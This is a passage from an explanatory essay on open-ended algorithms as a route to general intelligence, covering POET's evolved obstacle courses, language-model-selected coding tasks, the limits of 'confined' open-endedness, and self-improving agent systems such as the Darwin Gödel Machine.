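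Some of the best early evidence came from POET, a 2019 system by Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Clune and Kenneth Stanley. It evolved obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and kept only courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. Evolution strategies trained a walker for each course, and the system regularly tried walkers on one another's courses. POET produced walkers that could cross difficult courses on which direct training failed. This supports the idea that a varied set of tasks can provide intermediate steps that a single difficult goal lacks. But people had fixed the walker's body, the physics and the kinds of obstacles, so POET could never have generated a task that required language or arithmetic.

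Newer systems write tasks as computer code, which removes most of that limit, and use a language model to select the interesting ones. Language models thus make the search for tasks possible, much as they did the search for programs, but the criteria for what is interesting come from human writing. A way to evaluate small, learnable tasks is still much easier to obtain than a test of general intelligence, so Clune's proposal reduces the difficulty of writing a fitness function even if it doesn't remove it.

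Gideoni and colleagues call current program searches a "confined" form of open-endedness, because people still set the parts that matter most, such as the formulation of the problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits this description. Zhang and colleagues fixed its benchmarks and its rules for choosing parents, and left evolving the tasks alongside the agents for future work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a successor, Hyperagents, whose agents can also edit the procedure for making changes, and it reports gains in several domains.

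Even a fully open-ended system might not produce general intelligence, which evolution on Earth reached in only one living species. Such a system could keep inventing new, learnable puzzles that all reward the same narrow skills.
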